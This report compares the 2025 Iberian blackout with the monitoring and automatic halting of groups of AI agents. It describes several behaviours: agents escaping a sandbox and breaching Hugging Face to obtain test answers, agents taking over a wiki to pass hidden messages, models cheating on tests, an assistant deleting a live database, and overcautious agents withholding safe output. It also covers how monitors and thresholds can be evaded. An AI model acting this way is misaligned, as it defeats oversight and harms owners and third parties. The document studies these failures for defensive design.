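When a plant disconnected, it stopped absorbing reactive power from the grid. The Granada plants had been absorbing 165 Mvar, so their disconnection removed more absorption than the whole 500 MW reduction had. The lines that had carried their power north were also less loaded, so they consumed less reactive power. Both effects raised the voltage at neighbouring plants.

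Whether such a chain stops depends on two numbers. Let *s* be the rise in voltage for each Mvar of absorption lost, and *r* the absorption that disconnects for each further kilovolt. A first loss of *Q* raises the voltage by *sQ*, which causes a second loss of *rsQ*, and so on. The total is

*Q*(1 + *rs* + (*rs*)² + …) = *Q*/(1 − *rs*),

as long as *rs* is less than 1. Suppose the voltage rises by 0.02 kilovolts per Mvar and each kilovolt trips plants that absorb 40 Mvar. Then *rs* is 0.8, and the Granada loss of 165 Mvar grows to 825 before the chain stops. If each kilovolt trips plants absorbing 50 Mvar, *rs* is 1 and the chain does not stop until it runs out of plants.

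Fast voltage control lowers *s*, and well-spread protection settings lower *r*. Spain was weak on both. The real values also changed from second to second, so this calculation explains the runaway but does not reproduce it.

According to Albustami and Taha, the panel concluded that manual control was too slow for the final 38 seconds. Only equipment that responds automatically, such as generators, fast electronic compensators and the direct-current links, could still have limited the voltage. The panel's simulations showed that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade.

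### Load shedding in a high-voltage collapse

The defence plans of Spain and Portugal were built mainly for a shortage of generation. On 28 April there was a shortage, but high voltage was causing it:

1. The trips left Spain short of power. It drew more from France until its generators could no longer stay in step with the rest of Europe, and its frequency began to fall.
2. The plan first disconnected pumps at hydroelectric stations, then blocks of ordinary customers.
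3. Pumps and customers' motors absorb reactive power, so disconnecting them removed more absorption. The lines feeding them also became less loaded.
4. The voltage rose further and more generators tripped.
5. The frequency fell again and set off the next step.

Generator trips had also undone load shedding in 2003, but in Spain the load shedding itself helped to cause the trips. It could therefore reduce the shortage only while each megawatt of demand removed led to the loss of less than a megawatt of generation. Some of the disconnected neighbourhoods also had rooftop solar panels, so disconnecting them removed supply along with demand.

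*Spain’s Historic Blackout Blamed On Poor Voltage Control* (2025) lists six steps between 49.0 and 48.0 Hz, which all operated in less than 1.5 seconds. The frequency was therefore falling by at least 0.67 Hz per second, and the steps were on average less than 0.3 seconds apart. Less than a second after the last step, the frequency had dropped below 47.5 Hz, on its way to about 46.1 Hz, and the voltage had reached 470 kilovolts.

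To counter the oscillations, operators had switched the direct-current link with France to a mode that held its power constant. This made the shortage worse, because the link kept exporting power from Spain until the last moment.

The panel confirmed that the defence plans had met their requirements but judged them "not sufficiently equipped to prevent a fast, overvoltage-induced cascading collapse", as quoted in Power Magazine. This is a fair verdict on the design, but Bialek reports the panel's finding that the blackout would have happened even without load shedding. By 12:33:19 a plan that acted on frequency was too late, and a useful defence would have had to act on voltage at least half a minute earlier. An automatic cut-off for AI agents could fail in a similar way if it removed agents that were limiting a different problem.

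More inertia would not have prevented the blackout either. EPRI (2025) noted soon afterwards that the grid had plenty of it, and in the panel's simulations, Spain and Portugal fell out of step even with much more. The relays on the French border worked correctly, opening the lines when the two sides fell out of step, and the disturbance hardly affected the rest of Europe.

### What the panel recommended

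The panel made 22 recommendations. Several would let operators see trouble that was invisible or ambiguous in April 2025:

- Grid operators should use more PMUs to detect and locate oscillations in real time.
- They should see at every moment how much reactive power is still available, and track indicators that warn of rapid voltage changes.
- They should investigate each unexpected trip of a generator on ordinary days, because it may reveal a wrong protection setting.
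- They should have live data on small generators, down to individual local lines.

The last two address the largest gap. EPRI says that high voltage had frequently caused disconnections in Spain before April 2025. Each disconnection was a chance to find the settings that later spread the collapse.

Even Europe's scale for classifying grid incidents gave little warning of the collapse. *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026), which reproduces part of the panel's report, shows that neither oscillation met any criterion on the scale. The high voltage in Spain didn't count as a violation because it lasted less than 30 seconds.

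The panel wants generators to respond to voltage instead of running at a fixed power factor, and shunt reactors to switch automatically. It recommends that Spain keep its 400-kilovolt grid between 380 and 420 kilovolts, which would leave 15 to 20 kilovolts between normal operation and the point where plants may disconnect. It also recommends that plants change output more gradually, that grid operators check owners' protection settings, and that defence plans detect fast voltage changes and act on them before load shedding starts.

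These proposals fit the evidence well, and the technology for them exists. But designers of automatic reactors would have to test them against oscillations as well as steady high voltage. During the oscillations, operators disconnected reactors because the voltage was low, and a device that reconnected them on every upward swing could have worked against the damping.

Albustami and Taha propose an additional tool that calculates, for each possible event, whether the voltage at any plant's relay would cross its limit before voltage control could respond. In simulations, including one on a 2,000-bus model that reproduced the mechanism of the Iberian blackout, it flagged every event that led to a second trip within the relays' operating time. But the tool needs the relay settings and the voltages inside the plants, and investigators struggled to get such data even after the blackout. Where the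 data are missing, the tool can only report that it cannot rule out a trip at that plant.

The panel's recommendations are voluntary. Two of them amend proposals that followed a 2024 incident in south-eastern Europe, where the panel had seen similar causes. Spain began to act on the main recommendation in October 2025, when Red Eléctrica started to authorise renewable plants to control voltage.

### Who was responsible

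The panel did not assign liability. Grid operators and regulators wrote its report together. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* lists one expert from Red Eléctrica and three from the CNMC, Spain's energy regulator, among the panel's members. Experts from unaffected grids in Austria and Hungary led the work, which reduces the conflict of interest but does not remove it.

Red Eléctrica (2025) said that its defence systems had operated as planned but could not contain an incident of this kind. It later pointed out, in *El Expert Panel europeo confirma la secuencia de hechos* (2025), that the European expert panel's sequence of events matched its own. That agreement does not settle who should have prevented the blackout. UKERC, a British energy research centre, drew on Red Eléctrica's report in *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) when it said that some thermal power stations had underperformed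 at voltage control, "perhaps critically so".

In a review that Iberdrola and Endesa paid for, EPRI presents evidence that implicates the grid operator, Red Eléctrica. EPRI describes a long-standing problem with voltage control across the Spanish grid and says that the number of voltage-controlling units scheduled for 28 April was the lowest of 2025. Red Eléctrica's own development plan called for a minimum number of conventional generators at all times, and EPRI could not tell whether the operator had met it that day.

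The Spanish government's committee blamed both the grid operator, Red Eléctrica, and some power plants. According to Balkan Green Energy News, the committee found that Red Eléctrica had failed to replace the missing plant in time, and that some of the plants asked to lower the voltage had produced reactive power instead of absorbing it. The committee also thought that some plants had disconnected improperly.

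The rules deserve more of the blame than any of these parties gives them. A generator could pass the 75 per cent test and still respond too slowly to help in the final minute. Solar and wind plants that followed their instructions exactly made the voltage less stable. Red Eléctrica had recognised this gap and sent the CNMC a draft reform in 2021, but the regulator had not approved new rules when the blackout happened.

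In April 2026 the CNMC also opened proceedings against Red Eléctrica over alleged "very serious" breaches of electricity law, and against the large power companies over alleged "serious" ones. Bialek wrote in August that the results were not yet known.

The public debate was mostly about energy policy. Maturana and Blackburn (2026) report that the blackout raised doubts about Spain's reliance on renewable energy and its plan to close its nuclear plants, while the government denied that either had made the grid vulnerable. More conventional plants in the south-west would probably have helped by controlling the voltage there. Renewable plants with different settings could have done much the same, as they did in Portugal.

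### North Macedonia, three weeks later

High voltage also blacked out North Macedonia, on 18 May 2025. ENTSO-E (2026) reports that the country's grid had been running above its 420-kilovolt limit. All the transformers between the 400-kilovolt and 110-kilovolt networks tripped, which separated the two networks and cut off the country's supply.

The Macedonian failure was simpler because the voltage on the main grid was already above its limit, so an ordinary voltage display could have shown the danger. In Spain, the voltage on the main grid was mostly within national limits when plants began to disconnect, and the danger came from narrow margins and the effect of each trip on the next plant. A second panel recommended an action plan against high voltage for all of south-eastern Europe, and closer agreement among neighbouring operators on how to control voltage.

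## Monitoring and automatic limits for groups of AI agents

Researchers have published detailed proposals for monitoring large groups of AI agents and halting them automatically, but most of the necessary systems do not exist yet. Companies have built some of the parts, mainly ways to identify an agent and its owner. Experiments have measured how agents behave in teams and how well an automatic check stops dangerous actions.

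### Safe agents, unsafe groups

Developers usually train and test an AI agent on its own. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) reports that the resulting safety does not automatically carry over to a team built on the same model. On software and consulting tasks, teams of Anthropic's Claude agents acted less safely than single agents. One reason was diffusion of responsibility, with agents in a team checking less and more often ignoring or deflecting problems. Naming one agent as safety lead helped, as did a shared safety specification. Group chats and mutual criticism did not reliably help.

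The study covers only Claude models, and other models may behave differently. The remedy also requires authority over the whole team. A company can appoint a safety lead for its own agents, but nobody can appoint one for agents that belong to competitors.

*Worse Together* (2026) examines agents that each serve a different person when those people's requests compete for shared resources. In four simulated settings, the group as a whole did worse than when one agent served everyone. The single agent also sees every request, so better information sharing among separate agents might recover some of the loss.

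Limits on individual agents may not prevent a group from exhausting a shared resource. If 200 agents each need 0.6 per cent of a shared daily budget, no single agent's demand looks excessive, but together they need 120 per cent of the budget. A useful limit would have to apply to their combined use.

Reading the agents' messages may not be enough either. In *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues (2025) warn that agents could hide signals in ordinary text, so that harmful coordination looks harmless even to someone who sees every message. They present this as a threat to prepare for, not one that is already common. This risk is a good reason to monitor effects, such as prices and computing use, as well as messages.

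### A market with automatic halts

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind make the most complete proposal in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025). They argue that human-level general intelligence could first appear in a network of specialised agents rather than in a single system. To control such a network, they would have agents exchange services in a closed market with monitored gates to the internet and the financial system. Every agent would have a cryptographic identity tied to a legal owner, and a tamper-resistant ledger would record its actions.

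Software would track risk indicators in real time. These include a rapid rise in transactions between agents, one group taking an unusual share of the computing power, and agents creating new tools or new agents unusually fast. The proposed responses differ in severity:

| Scope | Automatic response |
|---|---|
| Particular agents or parts of the market | Raise the cost of transactions or limit the rate of requests |
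| Agents whose abilities or resources jump suddenly | Quarantine them and restrict their computing power |
| Dangerous functions | Disable them, for example tools that let agents modify themselves |
| The whole market | Pause all non-essential activity |

A halt would also alert analysts, who would have to classify the anomaly and, if necessary, contain it before the market could resume full operation. Tomašev and colleagues call for a safe way to restart agents after an unnecessary halt.

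Stopping one agent may not stop the work it has delegated. If an agent splits a task among three others and each of them does the same, 121 agents are involved after four rounds of delegation, and a stop command that reaches only the first leaves the other 120 working. The proposal therefore requires the market to track every delegated task.

Much of the oversight would be automatic because people could not review all this activity. The proposal acknowledges that this creates another danger, since anyone who took over the central controls, including a group of agents, could disable them or turn them against others. The paper sets no numerical thresholds and states that many of the measures still need to be developed.

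### Agents that learn the limits

An agent that knows a halt occurs at 1,000 transactions a minute can stay at 990. Tomašev and colleagues expect advanced agents to do this, and recommend thresholds that change and that agents cannot see.

Agents could soon work out a secret limit, because they can notice when it takes effect. An agent could locate a fixed threshold between 0 and 1,000 transactions a minute to within 10 in seven tries by halving the range each time. A random threshold is harder to exploit. If the market sets a new one at random each minute, between 600 and 1,000, an agent making 700 transactions a minute has a 25 per cent chance of triggering a halt each minute and a 94 per cent chance within ten minutes. But a harmless agent making legitimate transactions at the same rate would be halted just as often.

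Hidden limits could also make it harder to coordinate different protection schemes. In 2011, the operators watching Path 44 in California had no alarm for the threshold that eventually triggered San Diego's disconnection. Market operators could share thresholds with one another and hide them from agents, but this becomes difficult if they use AI agents for monitoring.

Choosing a threshold also requires knowing how agents normally behave. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy over 24 months of releases. One of their twelve measures scores how consistently an agent succeeds or fails when it repeats a task. If it succeeds in a fraction *p* of its attempts, the score is

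(2*p* − 1)².

An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, one that succeeds 90 per cent of the time scores 0.64, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. The tests covered agents working alone, and newer models may be more consistent. Still, the more an agent's ordinary behaviour varies, the harder it is to set a limit that detects real problems without often halting agents unnecessarily.

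### The gap between companies

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), prepared for the Australian government, describes a "population-scale monitoring gap". A company may see everything its own agents do and still miss a harmful pattern that spans many companies.

An example is a market where shopping agents choose their owners' insurer or energy supplier. One supplier cuts its price slightly, and many agents switch to it at once. The surge leads the supplier to raise its price, so the agents all move to the next cheapest, which then raises its price too. Each agent gets its owner a good deal, and the harm is visible only to someone who can see the switching across the whole market.

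To close the gap, Reid and colleagues recommend that companies report incidents to one another and pool data so that shared software can detect such patterns. The software could then slow or pause the agents in stages, much as stock exchanges suspend trading when prices move too far too fast.

Another proposal is a compulsory delay between an agent's decision and the resulting transaction. This would give people more time to react, but it might not calm the market. If every agent waits an hour, they all still act at the same time, and on prices that are an hour old. Delay also weakened the damping controller on the Pacific DC Intertie. Delays of different lengths would probably work better because they would spread out the transactions.

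### What is in place

The operator of a shared marketplace could monitor the agents that use it, but the open internet has no such operator. Reid and colleagues say the infrastructure for monitoring whole populations of agents there does not currently exist.

Some of the parts needed to monitor groups of AI agents exist. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which started in Australia in January 2026, lets the merchant and the banks recognise that an agent made a purchase. This helps trace a bad transaction, but it does not show whether thousands of agents are making the same mistake.

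Counting agents is hard without reliable identities. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had more than 1.5 million of them, but security researchers could identify only about 17,000 human owners, or one for every 88 agents. A monitor that treated each agent as an independent source could count agreement among one person's agents as a broad consensus.

A stop command also has to reach the agents in time. Reid and colleagues describe a hypothetical purchasing agent that checks its $20,000 spending limit once, at the start of a negotiation lasting several days. Its owner lowers the limit to $10,000 partway through, but the agent does not check again and closes a deal above the new limit. An agent that checked every ten minutes would learn of the change after five minutes on average, which is quick enough for a negotiation but far too slow for automated trading.

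Halting agents across several companies is harder still. Other industries have working versions of most of the necessary parts, including automatic halts and joint emergency response. But Reid and colleagues write that no standards body has brought the operators together to build a shared system for agents. It is also unclear whether the law would protect an operator that interrupted other companies' business. If that uncertainty made a company hesitate, an automatic halt could lose much of its intended speed.

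### When an error spreads

The time available depends on how fast an error spreads from agent to agent. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) apply a standard contagion model to this question. Both are economists in the US Federal Reserve System, writing in a personal capacity.

In their model, one agent starts out compromised, for example by a malicious instruction. Each agent has *c* contacts on average, and the problem crosses each link with probability *q*. The number that matters is the branching ratio,

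β = *cq*,

which is roughly how many others each compromised agent compromises in turn. Below 1, the outbreak dies out after reaching about 1/(1 − β) agents on average. The same condition determined whether the chain of trips in Spain would stop. Above 1, the problem may still die out early, but if it takes off it reaches a share *S* of all agents, where

*S* = 1 − e^(−β*S*).

| Branching ratio | Size of the outbreak |
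|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 agents on average |
| 0.8 | 5 agents on average |
| 1.2 | 31% of all agents, if it takes off |
| 1.5 | 58% of all agents, if it takes off |
| 2 | 80% of all agents, if it takes off |

A small change near the threshold can therefore make a large difference. A group with 20 contacts per agent and a 10 per cent chance of transmission has a ratio of 2. Using different models could reduce the chance of transmission, because an attack that works on one model may fail on another. If that chance fell to 4 per cent, the ratio would be 0.8, which is below the threshold.

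Another defence is to divide the agents into ten isolated segments. If agents replace their outside contacts with the same number inside their own segment, an outbreak that starts in one segment can reach at most 8 per cent of all agents. If they do not replace those contacts, the ratio falls from 2 to 0.2 and the outbreak dies out almost at once. But an attacker who starts in all ten segments could still reach 80 per cent of agents if the contacts are replaced.

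The model assumes that links form at random, which is unrealistic if many agents rely on a few popular services. Suppose 99 agents in 100 have 10 contacts and the other has 500. The average is 14.9, and with a 5 per cent chance of transmission the simple formula gives a ratio of 0.75. But a random link often leads to one of the highly connected agents, which can pass the problem on to hundreds more. Allowing for this raises the ratio to about 8.7. Someone who monitored only the average number of contacts would wrongly conclude that the group was safe.

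The formula also leaves out time. If the branching ratio is 2 and each step takes a minute, an outbreak reaches about 60 agents in five minutes and 2,000 in ten. Detecting it after five minutes instead of ten would prevent about 97 per cent of the cases.

Early detection helps much less if a single fault, such as a bad update to a shared model, affects all the agents at once. Nagaraj and Lee assume that monitoring takes effect after the harmful action, so they conclude that only prevention can reduce the risk of irreversible harm from such a fault. Preventive measures include relying less on any single model, removing dangerous permissions and checking actions before they happen.

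Agents can also enlarge a shared shock by copying one another. If each agent passes on a fraction λ of the others' average behaviour, copying multiplies the shock by 1/(1 − λ) in the model, which is 2 when λ is 0.5 and 5 when it is 0.8. Copying alone creates no risk to the whole system in this model, because independent errors still cancel out in a large group. It becomes a separate danger if agents copy more under stress, which would be worth monitoring. The model's numbers are only illustrative, and nobody yet knows what λ would be for a real group of agents.

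### A scenario for power grids

Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, imagine how such a group could cause a blackout. This is a scenario, not an observation. The authors, at the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, assume that AI agents operate at every level of the grid, from household appliances to cross-border trading, and describe four patterns that might emerge:

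- Trading agents copy one another, so a minor signal such as a favourable weather forecast sets off a price bubble.
- Pricing agents learn to raise prices together without any agreement.
- Agents that follow the market, bet against it or manipulate it make prices swing unpredictably.
- Agents that coordinate the grid develop efficient codes that people cannot read.

The fourth pattern leads to the blackout. Because the codes keep changing, operators can no longer tell normal messages from suspicious ones. A malfunction or an attacker then disrupts coordination among the agents, the agents stop balancing the grid properly, and failures spread from one part of the grid to the next.

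The paper cites research that supports some of the individual steps. In one simulation, AI systems that set prices for charging electric cars showed moderate signs of collusion. The full chain has much less support. If five independent steps each had a 20 per cent chance of happening, all five would happen only about once in 3,000 cases. The paper argues that the steps reinforce one another, which would make the chain more likely, but a scenario cannot show by how much.

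Operators could notice a falling frequency or a rising voltage without understanding the agents' codes. Existing grid sensors would therefore still be useful in this scenario, although they might detect the trouble late.

### Checking each action before it happens

*Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) reports measurements from a much smaller grid problem, a simulated local grid with 26 solar plants. Some of the plants had to hold back output to keep the voltage from rising more than 5 per cent above normal. An agent could ask to release some of that output, and a separate program, called a gate, allowed or refused each request. All 1,654 test requests were close to the voltage limit.

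Such gates commonly simulate an action on a model of the grid before allowing it. But the agent and the gate often rely on the same data, so false data can cause errors in both. Suppose the voltage limit is 1.05 times normal, the real voltage is 1.043, and an agent requests an action that would raise it by 0.010, to 1.053. If an attacker makes the voltage look like 1.036, the gate predicts 1.046 and approves the action, which breaks the limit.

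Xia's gate also takes readings from up to four smart meters that the attacker does not control. It approves a request only if, at each meter,

reading + predicted rise ≤ limit.

In the example it would calculate 1.053 and refuse. It can also try out a quarter or half of the requested change and compare the result with the prediction. The meter check takes about 0.2 milliseconds to calculate once the readings have arrived. Xia compared this gate with several alternatives:

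| Gate | Unsafe requests approved under attack | Safe requests rejected without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Grid model with standard tests for bad data | 95% | 3% |
| The same with a 1% safety margin | 22% | 100% |
| The same with new readings from the attacked source | 94% | 3% |
| The same with independent meters and a trial step | 3% | 22% |

A stricter limit was therefore a poor substitute for independent evidence. The new gate rejected 22 per cent of safe requests, but that share would probably be lower in ordinary operation, where fewer requests are so close to the limit.

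The 3 per cent figure understates the risk from an attacker who has studied the gate. At first, attacks designed against the gate got 87 per cent of unsafe requests approved by making it underestimate the voltage rise. After Xia corrected this flaw, the best attack succeeded 20 per cent of the time. The gate also approved 12 per cent of unsafe requests when incorrect records put a solar plant on the wrong one of the three phases in the grid model.

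Xia then tested three Claude models as the agents. Without a gate, they usually checked the independent meters without being told to, and none of their decisions on 174 unsafe requests with false data broke the voltage limit. But their caution meant that they released only 68 to 76 per cent of the solar output that was safe to release. When Xia planted a note telling them they did not need to verify anything, two of the models approved a total of three unsafe requests, all of which the gate would have blocked.

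Xia also gave two of the models the gate as a tool, and compared voluntary with compulsory use. The models used it in at least 93 per cent of voluntary cases, and making it compulsory did not reduce violations. One model had 10 violations in 164 unsafe cases with voluntary use and 12 with compulsory use; the other had 11 and 14. The gate's errors caused nearly all of these violations. A simple program that never used the gate voluntarily caused 72 violations when use was voluntary and none when it was compulsory, although it then released no solar output. A compulsory gate therefore matters most for agents that cannot be trusted to check their own work.

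These agents worked one at a time, but agents working as a group could make requests that are safe individually and unsafe together. Suppose the voltage is at 1.040 and two agents each ask to raise it by 0.007. Either request alone would bring it to a safe 1.047, but together they would bring it to 1.054. A gate that assessed both requests from the same meter reading would approve both. To prevent this, it would have to handle them one after the other or reserve part of the remaining margin for each request it had already approved.

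## Which features of grid protection AI systems share and which they lack

Grid protection depends on seven features of power grids and the organisations that run them. AI systems have some of these features. Grids themselves have several of them only in part, as the blackouts showed, so AI systems have to be compared with real grids rather than an ideal one.

### A measure of system-wide stress

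Frequency is useful because the size of a sudden drop shows roughly how much generation has been lost, wherever the generator was.

AI agents obey no comparable law of balance. Their computing use, messages and spending can be measured, and the companies that run the most capable models on their own servers can count much of this activity. But harmful work uses the same computing power as useful work. In spring 2026, OpenAI agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and used it to pass messages to one another. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports roughly 18,000 posts over two months. That is about 300 a day, which would hardly show in a large AI company's total traffic. Outside researchers discovered the takeover, which none of the monitoring in place had caught.

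Tomašev and colleagues expect that a group of agents could become dangerously capable without a clear point at which this happens. They suggest tracking the complexity of tasks that groups can complete but no single agent can, and whether agents form stable clusters with heavy traffic. Trends in these measures could give some warning, but nobody knows what levels would indicate danger.

Grids have no single measure of stress either. In Ohio, frequency stayed normal for an hour while lines failed, and in Spain it stayed normal until the last few seconds, so engineers also watch voltage, phase angles and damping. A similar set of partial measures might work for AI agents. Grid limits come from physics (zero damping, for example) or equipment ratings, but limits for agents would have to come from experience.

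### A model that recordings can test

AI developers have better data than grid engineers. They can log every message and command, and they can test copies of an agent in the same situation thousands of times, which nobody can do with a continent's grid. If an agent completes 3,000 independent runs without a failure, developers can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate in that situation is below 1 in 1,000.

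That result may not hold in even a slightly different situation. Rabanser and colleagues check whether agents still succeed when someone rewords the instructions, renames a command or changes the order of the fields in a file, because such trivial changes can make an agent fail. By contrast, relabeling a generator's controls doesn't change how the generator behaves. Developers replace their models every few months, so last year's recordings may describe agents that are no longer in use. Simulating a group of interacting agents also requires copies of other companies' agents.

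The western grid model of 1996 made wrong predictions even though its equations were known, but engineers could then check and correct its parts separately. A simulation of language models that didn't match their recorded behaviour would be harder to repair, because a language model has no separate, adjustable part for each kind of behaviour.

### Failures that engineers can list in advance

N-1 security works from a list of elements that might fail. A company could draw up a similar list for its agents, including the loss of a model provider, a bad update to a shared model, a stolen password and an exhausted budget. It could then cause each failure in a test copy of the system and see whether the rest of the system kept working. This would be worth doing now and needs no new science.

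The list would not cover everything an agent might try. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well agents built on two of its models could carry out cyberattacks in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment without internet access. Arnold and Llerena (2026) report in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the agents exploited a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, to get the answers to the test. A list could have included the entry "the sandbox fails", even though it could not have named the flaw. Studying that case would have meant working out what the agents could then reach.

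According to Rabanser and colleagues, the US nuclear regulator models thousands of possible reactor failures, and aviation aims for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Tests of AI agents, by contrast, mostly report an average success rate, which counts a badly formatted answer and a deleted file as equal failures.

Grid planners' lists of possible failures were also incomplete. They omitted the defective relays of 1996, the interacting protection schemes of 2011 and the inverters that misread frequency in 2016. Planning for the listed failures still kept most ordinary ones from spreading. For an AI agent, how much a list can cover depends mainly on the agent's tools. An agent that can only read invoices and draft replies has few ways to fail, while one with a general-purpose computer and an internet connection has too many to list.

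### An emergency action that does limited harm

Before utilities shed load, they know roughly how much disruption it will cause. Each step disconnects a set share of customers, and in Britain in 2019 everyone who was disconnected had power again within 45 minutes.

A company that runs its own model can stop an agent just as quickly by refusing the agent's requests. When there is time, it can also stop the agent in an orderly way. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some internal work with its Astra model until stronger security controls were in place. An agent that has saved its progress can continue later.

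Halting an agent does not undo what it has already done. Rabanser and colleagues cite a Replit coding assistant that deleted a live database despite instructions not to, and an OpenAI agent that made a purchase without the user's confirmation. The owner can restore a deleted database from a backup if there is one, but a payment or an email has already reached someone else.

Stopping agents in the middle of a task wastes any work they haven't saved. There seem to be no published measurements of this loss, but a rough calculation shows how much it depends on how often agents save their progress. Suppose 10,000 agents are each working on a two-hour task. If they save nothing along the way, a sudden halt catches them halfway on average and wastes 10,000 hours of work. If they save every six minutes, they lose an average of three minutes each, or 500 hours in total.

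Stopping a task between two steps that belong together is a more serious problem. An agent might have deleted a customer's record from one system but not yet added it to another. If agents spend 2 per cent of their time in such gaps, the halt leaves 200 tasks in this state, and saved progress alone doesn't repair them. Databases avoid the problem with transactions, which either complete every step or undo them all, but few actions between companies work this way. Operators could let agents finish the second step before stopping, though this would also give a misbehaving agent more time.

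Load shedding can have unexpected effects too, as when it raised the voltage in Spain, but a utility at least knows which customers each switch disconnects. Few companies are likely to know everything that depends on their agents. Nobody can halt every copy of an open-weight model, because anyone can download and run it.

The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announces recommendations, not yet law, that would require AI companies to have verified shutdown procedures and let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. A useful test of such a procedure would measure both how long the shutdown takes and how many tasks it leaves half-finished.

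### Protection that fails separately

A protective relay is a different kind of equipment from the line it protects, so the two rarely fail for the same reason. AI companies often use one AI model to check another, and this protects them only if the two make different mistakes.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the wrong answers that many models gave to multiple-choice questions. In one set of 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33 per cent. In another set of 349 models, the figure was 42 per cent, against 13 per cent for random choice. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. As models improve, their remaining mistakes may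 therefore become more alike.

Suppose that 2 per cent of an agent's actions are wrong and that a checker misses 10 per cent of those errors. Then 0.2 per cent of all actions are wrong and get through. If the checker instead repeats the agent's mistake in 60 per cent of those cases, 1.2 per cent get through, six times as many.

Shared errors can also remove the benefit of having many separate decision-makers. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers that each used a randomly chosen model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If the rankings were unrelated, only 0.75²⁰, or 0.3 per cent, of applicants would get no interviews, but in the simulation about 20 per cent got none. Some of them may have been unsuited to the job, so error may not explain the whole difference.

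Taking a majority vote among models can be less accurate than using the best one. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that those that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. For 98.4 per cent of questions, at least one model had the right answer. Shared errors only partly explain the vote's lower accuracy, because the vote also gave the weakest models the same weight as the best one.

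For numerical forecasts, the cost of shared errors is easy to calculate. If *n* forecasters are equally accurate and the correlation between the errors of any two is ρ, their average is as good as that of

*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.77 between models from three companies on 568 questions. The three together are therefore worth about 1.2 independent models. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for people, and at 0.2 three people would be worth 2.1. This comparison is loose, because the human figures come from another study, and an unlikely event makes all reasonable forecasters wrong in the same direction.

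Models can look similar because they choose the same tempting wrong answers. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for this across 38 models and ten tests. For each question, they estimated how strongly the wrong answers attracted the other models, then scored how much a given pair agreed beyond what this predicted, from 0 (no extra agreement) to 1 (the maximum). To measure how similar the patterns in two models' text were, they compressed the models' answers to unrelated questions together, since texts with shared patterns compress better. The pairs with the most similar patterns scored 0.167 for agreement, and those with the least similar scored 0.086. Similarity in what the answers meant made almost no difference.

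Models therefore share more errors than tempting answers alone would produce, and choosing dissimilar models might roughly halve the excess. But these studies used exam questions, job applications and forecasts, so they don't show how often two models would overlook the same dangerous action, which is what matters for protection.

AI systems can also be protected by mechanisms that don't use AI, such as a spending cap or an independent meter. These are the closest equivalent to a relay, and they cannot make the same mistake as a language model that misunderstands something. However, they enforce only what a programmer can write as a rule. A $500 cap blocks a $600 payment but not a $400 payment to a fraudster.

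Grid engineers have also failed to keep protection separate, as with FirstEnergy's backup server and the Florida turbine's voting. Tomašev and colleagues say that their layers of defence would be robust if the layers' failures were largely uncorrelated. The evidence on shared errors makes it doubtful that layers relying on similar models would meet this condition.

### Components that work around their limits

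Some AI agents look for ways past their limits, which a transmission line does not do, and this is the best reason to doubt that grid protection can transfer to AI systems. In the July incident, about 1,200 agents found a message board and 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Arnold and Llerena quote the evaluation organisation METR, which found that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tests. In one case, a model that was supposed to update a web app instead produced a screenshot of a fake version.

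The July incident may make ordinary agents look riskier than they are, because OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity and the task was to attack computers. The cheating that METR describes is harder to dismiss, because some of it happened during ordinary programming work.

Grid users can work around limits too, for example by building a data centre just below the size that a rule covers. But this takes months or years, which gives regulators time to respond. OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face within hours, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

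Designers of limits for AI agents therefore have to assume that the agents will probe those limits. The safest limits remove a capability altogether, for example by keeping very little money in an agent's payment account. OpenAI's sandbox was supposed to do this, but it relied on software, which can have unknown flaws. A computer with no physical connection to the internet would have been safer, though less useful for many tasks.

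### An authority that can demand data

The European Union and California both require AI companies to report serious incidents. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents and possible remedies to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". A report doesn't count as an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. A voluntary code, which OpenAI has signed, sets deadlines of five days for cybersecurity breaches and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

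California's law, SB 53, gives developers 15 days to report a critical incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Arnold and Llerena note that three of the law's four kinds of critical incident require actual harm. The fourth requires a model to deceive its developer to escape control, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. New York and Illinois use the same definition.

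Companies and officials have applied these duties unevenly:

| Incident | What happened under the EU rules | What happened in California |
|---|---|---|
| German wiki, spring 2026 | OpenAI filed a report; the Commission did not say when | Not a trigger for the law |
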